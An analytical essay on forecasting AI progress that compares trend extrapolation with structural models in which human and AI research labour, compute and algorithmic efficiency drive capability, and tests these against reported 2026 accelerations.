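A gain that depends on scale can keep growing without any new research. A modern transformer's efficiency relative to LSTMs would rise by about 63% a year simply because developers train it with 4.1 times as much compute each year. This is a 2.2-fold gain in efficiency for every tenfold increase in compute. The same series of models would show no yearly improvement if measured against an ordinary transformer.

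Research staff grew over the same years, so an analyst who compares efficiency with headcount will credit researchers with this gain. If half of a threefold yearly improvement (on a logarithmic scale) came from larger training runs, the returns to research effort would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the estimated effect of doubling past effort would also halve. Someone still had to invent the transformer, but the size of the later gain is weak evidence of how many people were working to improve it.

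What this means for the formula depends on the models in the sample. If all of them are transformers that scale in the same way, the extra saving just makes the slope on compute steeper, and the formula needs neither a labour term nor an interaction to capture it. If the sample mixes designs that scale differently, or if new ideas keep helping large models more than small ones, the value of research depends on the compute available to use it:

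logit(score) = a + b · log(compute) + d · log(past effort) + e · log(compute) · log(past effort)

A positive e means that the same research raises the scores of large models more than those of small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case where capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic quality, whichever is smaller. If quality is 10 and compute is 5, capability is 25, and doubling quality changes nothing. If compute rises to 20, capability is 200, and doubling quality doubles it. If capability worked this way, a forecast with separate terms for compute and research would greatly overstate what a company with few chips could gain by hiring.

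The same paper offers another explanation for the link between efficiency and scale. Researchers may have looked for ideas that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they might instead look for ideas that work at a fixed scale, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

The NanoGPT speedrun gives this explanation some support, since contestants made training about 33 times as fast without more hardware. The comparison is loose because the contest measures time rather than operations, and some entries save time by using the chips more efficiently. But if researchers do adapt this way, an interaction estimated from years of fast compute growth would understate how much they could achieve once that growth slowed.

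## What forecasts that include labour say differently

Several research groups have replaced the baseline's date term with an equation for how research effort improves algorithms. The resulting forecasts match the baseline's as long as staff and compute keep growing at their usual rates, but differ when hiring, compute or the use of AI in research departs from its trend.

### Adding up research effort

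The simplest method comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which counts three inputs to research: people, experiment compute, and the inference compute that runs AI systems as researchers. Growth in research effort is the average growth of these inputs, weighted by their shares of research costs:

effort growth = sum of (share of costs × growth of input)

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so an input that triples each year grows at ln 3, or 1.10.

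Cost shares can serve as weights if companies spend where it helps most. A company that would gain more from spending an extra $1 million on researchers than on chips should keep hiring until the two gains are equal. At that point, each input's share of costs equals its elasticity. If researchers make up a third of costs, 1% more researchers adds about 0.33% to research effort. If a company misjudges what helps, its cost shares reflect its beliefs rather than the true elasticities.

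The paper's return to research (efficiency growth divided by effort growth) is 1 regardless of the cost shares. People and experiment compute each roughly tripled every year, so any weighted average of the two also roughly tripled. The paper assumes that AI's share of costs was still low.

To predict what happens when one input stops growing, forecasters need to know each input's share of the cost, and companies don't publish those shares. The best available figure is a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.

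### If hiring stops

Suppose that people make up a third of research costs and experiment compute the other two thirds, and that both triple every year. Effort then triples each year, and so does efficiency. If the company stops adding staff but keeps buying chips at the same pace, effort growth becomes:

1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × ln 3 = 0.73

With a return of 1, efficiency growth falls from 3 times a year to about 2.1 in the long run. If training compute grows 4.5 times a year, effective compute then grows about 9.4 times a year instead of 13.5.

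The slowdown is gradual because efficiency depends on all past research. It is much worse if people and compute are strict complements, because extra chips then add nothing once hiring stops.

| Yearly growth after hiring stops | Trend | Cost-share formula | Strict complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, first year | 3.0 times | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| Efficiency, second year | 3.0 times | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
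| Efficiency, third year | 3.0 times | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Efficiency, long run | 3.0 times | 2.1 times | no growth |
| Effective compute, long run | 13.5 times | 9.4 times | 4.5 times |

(The yearly figures assume that researchers don't duplicate one another's work.)

These differences are small compared with the scatter in benchmark scores. With the slope of 0.79 fitted by Mertens and colleagues, the trend forecast would be only 0.14 logits too high after two years under the cost-share formula, predicting 53% for a model that scores 50%. The gap would take about five years to reach 0.5 logits, the typical scatter between models from one company. If compute and labour are strict complements, the gap would reach 0.35 logits in two years. Existing estimates of how easily compute replaces labour are too uncertain to rule out either case.

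In the long run, efficiency growth falls by the same proportion as effort growth, so calculating the result doesn't require knowing the return to research. It does require knowing how fast efficiency was growing beforehand. If the true rate were 10 times a year, as Anson Ho guesses for software as a whole, stopping hiring would reduce it to 4.6 times a year.

### If compute slows or AI labour grows

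The same formula can represent other breaks. The next table compares the formula with the baseline, which uses the actual growth of training compute but assumes efficiency keeps tripling every year.

| What changes | Growth in effective compute, baseline | With the effort formula |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5 times | 13.5 times |
| Hiring stops | 13.5 times | 9.4 times |
| Compute growth halves | 6.4 times | 4.4 times |
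| Hiring stops and compute growth halves | 6.4 times | 3.1 times |
| AI labour takes 10% of costs and grows 100-fold a year | 13.5 times | 19 times |

All the figures are long-run yearly rates calculated from illustrative inputs. Halving compute growth means halving its logarithmic rate, so training compute grows by a factor of 2.1 a year and experiment compute by a factor of 1.7. In the last row, people make up 30% of costs and experiments 60%, and both still triple each year.

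The two forecasts differ when compute growth slows, even if hiring continues as before, because fewer chips also mean fewer experiments. The baseline includes the direct effect of smaller training runs but does not include the effect of fewer experiments on algorithmic progress.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. The paper's main forecasting model excludes labour. In it, the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only through experiment compute. Because horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of horizons.

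OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. Under the model, this slowdown means AI systems would first complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

The forecast depends on a stable relationship between compute and horizons. Whitfill and colleagues checked this in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods stay the same and only compute varies. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, though the trend levelled off somewhat among the largest models. When they allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

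In an appendix, they add labour:

horizon growth = s · [compute growth + r · (w · staff growth + (1 − w) · compute growth)]

Here s is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to effective compute (about 0.45), r is the return to research (0.95), and w is labour's weight in research (0.67). If OpenAI's staff grows 1.6 times a year, halving compute growth slows the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

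Compute therefore accounts for about 90% of the growth in horizons and staff for about 10%. If hiring stopped and compute stayed on trend, the doubling time would rise from seven months to just under eight. Labour contributes so little, despite its large weight, because OpenAI's staff grew much more slowly than its compute. If staff grew threefold, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes, labour would account for about a quarter of the growth.

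### Forecasts in which AI does the research

Other models count AI systems as part of the research workforce. An early example is the compute-centric model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. It built on Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI with human-level general ability and when developers could afford it.

Davidson divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. As effective compute rises, AI systems take over a growing share of them, from 20% to 100%. Their work adds to research effort, and the resulting progress lets them take over more tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the new calculations moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043.

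METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, uses a compact equation for this feedback:

research output = (staff / (1 − f))^α · compute^ζ

The fraction f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so raising f from 50% to 75% has the same effect as doubling the staff. If α is 0.25, doubling the staff raises research output by 19%.

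In the model, staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by only 10% a year. Progress continues anyway because AI takes over more of the work, and in the median forecast AI does 99% of research tasks by 2032. Labour's weight relative to compute has only a modest effect on that date, because AI labour and compute both grow quickly. The results depend much more on how quickly ideas become harder to find and on how much extra effective compute it takes to automate more tasks.

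The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has a more detailed model. The model combines human programmers and AI agents into a single measure of coding labour, which it then combines with experiment compute. It also includes a term for research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. For growth in human staff, it uses a series of assumed yearly figures.

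In August 2026 the group published a simplified version that predicts when AI will be able to replace a company's programmers. It uses three numbers: how many times faster AI makes coding today (the uplift), how quickly the gain is growing, and the uplift at which AI could do the whole job. The part that grows exponentially is the uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1 means no gain:

months left = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

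Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put the present uplift at 2, the target at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months. With those values, uplift would reach the target in 21 months, or about May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's employees, would move the date to November 2027. A present uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, would move it to spring 2030.

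*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks whether this feedback could keep AI progress accelerating with no further growth in staff or chips. Assuming a return to research of 1, it calculates that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain over a period when its models gained 16 points. Even if accurate, that self-reported gain is only about 9% per point. The paper notes that the gain per point has been rising, so the condition might be met later.

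Neither a count of human staff nor a constant date term can produce this kind of acceleration, because the extra labour comes from AI.

### How much weight labour gets

Forecasters disagree widely about labour's weight in research. METR's simpler model gives it between 12% and 35% of the combined weight of labour and compute, while Whitfill and colleagues give it 67%. In the hiring scenario above, efficiency would grow 2.6-fold a year and effective compute 11.8-fold if labour's weight were 12%, compared with 1.4-fold and 6.5-fold if it were 67%.

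Interviews offer a rough check. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered what would happen if each employee were replaced by 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast. They thought this 900-fold increase in labour might make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster, with compute for experiments as the main limit.

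If the pace of progress is proportional to labour raised to some power, those answers imply a power of between 0.10 and 0.44. A weight of one third predicts a speed-up of about 10 times, which is within the range, while a weight of 67% predicts about 95 times, which is far above it. However, if labour and compute are complements, each further increase in labour helps less than the one before, so the effect of a 900-fold increase would understate the effect of ordinary hiring. The answers also come from only five people, who were recruited through the interviewers' contacts and all emphasised their uncertainty.

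### Comparing the forecasts with later results

The table separates the inputs that forecasters took from data from those they had to judge.

| Forecast | Mostly from data | Mostly judged |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | Past growth in compute | Compute needed for human-level AI, pace of automation |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Growth in horizons and compute, slope within model families | Role of labour, OpenAI's future compute |
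| METR's simpler model | Near-term growth in compute | Efficiency growth, labour's weight, share of tasks automated |
| AI Futures Project's model | Time horizons, company revenue, employee surveys | Present uplift, its future growth, the level needed for full automation |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Growth in efficiency, staff and chips | Cost shares, effect of AI on research |

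Davidson's model has had one detailed check, a 2025 comparison by John Crox with Epoch AI's data for 2020–2025, according to Astral Codex Ten. AI feedback had barely begun to affect progress in those years, so the comparison is a weak test of the part of the model that deals with AI labour. According to the article, even a forecast of 2043 is too late, but Bio Anchors' omission of AI feedback can't explain why progress outpaced its forecast, since that feedback had barely begun.

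Time horizons have grown much faster than the old trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that they now double about every 3.6 months, while Whitfill and colleagues used seven months. At the seven-month rate, the horizon of about an hour in March 2025 would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. Public models reached up to 27 hours, although METR measured this on new and harder tasks.

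Under the compute-only model, horizons could grow this fast only if the exponential growth rate of compute had nearly doubled, for example from 4.5 to about 19 times a year. Nothing suggests an increase that large. Whitfill and colleagues warned that their model would stop working if AI labour began to speed up research without a matching increase in compute. The model's prediction about a compute slowdown is still untested, because they assumed the slowdown would begin in about 2028.

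The AI Futures Project grades its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By August, the group put the figure at 70–90%. These grades test the scenario as a whole, and no forecast that leaves out research labour was graded on the same measures.

The AI Futures Project has both raised and lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed smaller gains from AI before that point. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, after time horizons grew faster than expected.

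In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which gave these forecasts a harder test. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that measured benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even with the settings of Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster.

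The model may have been less wrong than this suggests. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times, based on models from all developers, would put AI's contribution at roughly 1.3 times. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

A forecast based only on human staff would have missed the acceleration altogether, because Anthropic's headcount grew slightly more slowly after 2024 than before.

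Lifland and colleagues then made new forecasts of when AI could replace a company's best human researchers.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the research gain per capability point | July or December 2027 |
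| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's work that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |

The full model gives the earliest date partly because it allows AI's help to speed up further progress. But fewer than one in 25 of the simulations with Kokotajlo's settings had reached a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, so the new forecast relies on outcomes that were very unlikely under the model. The forecast moves later if the simulations must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. A forecaster who extrapolated the latest trend would still have moved the date to 2027.

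### Simple trends or structural models

The main argument for a simple trend is that it needs fewer guesses. The baseline has three coefficients, all estimated from data. METR's simpler model has eight parameters and the AI Futures Project's model has 33. According to METR, changing one of those 33 can move the date when AI could replace programmers from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets how much more or less time each doubling of the time horizon takes than the one before, and METR (2026) points out that there is little data on it.

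A physicist who writes as titotal objected that the group's earlier model lacked a strong theoretical justification and had not been validated against existing data. The group replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that it had never told people to trust the model completely and that it also used other evidence. That is a reasonable defence of publishing the model, but it does not show that the extra detail makes the forecast more accurate.

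Agreement between forecasting methods can also create too much confidence. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project found that forecasts based on coding uplift, company revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

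Structural models also depend heavily on the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which the baseline's date term measures, so they still need a good estimate of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* simulates whether AI progress could keep accelerating with fixed compute and staff, and finds that it does in 49% of cases. Uncertainty about efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in that result, more than all the other inputs combined.

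The argument for a structural model is that it can represent a break in the trend, whereas the baseline gives the same forecast whether a company stops hiring or doubles its staff. Moore's law and Wright's law differ in a similar way. Moore's law relates progress in computer chips to the date, while Wright's law relates falling costs to cumulative production. They give the same forecast while production grows steadily, but only Wright's law predicts a slowdown if production stalls.

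A structural model can also help answer policy questions. The AI Futures Project uses its model to estimate how government limits on compute for AI development would affect progress. A trend fitted to years without such limits has no term for their effect on research. The group's model gave the November speed-up a low probability, but a fixed trend allows for no speed-up from AI.

No published backtest appears to compare forecasts with and without research labour on the same AI results. METR thinks a backtest of its simpler model is probably infeasible, because AI did very little of the research before 2025 and the model is mainly about what happens when AI does more of it. The closest evidence is the Stockfish study by Erdil and colleagues, in which adding research effort, measured by tests run on computers rather than by human labour, slightly improved predictions of later results.

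A useful backtest could fit both kinds of model to data up to September 2025 and compare their forecasts for the following year. The first test should use the true staff and compute figures for that year, to check whether the effort equation is right. The second should use the models' own predictions of those figures, as in a real forecast. A structural model could pass the first test and fail the second if hiring or the use of AI in research is hard to predict.

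Even then, the data contain few breaks in the trend. The release of reasoning models in late 2024 changed it, but nobody has shown that a change in research labour was the cause. The acceleration since late 2025 is a better test, but METR's estimate of AI's contribution is a guess that relies partly on evidence Anthropic redacted. With so few cases, a model with dozens of adjustable parameters could match them all and still predict the next break badly.
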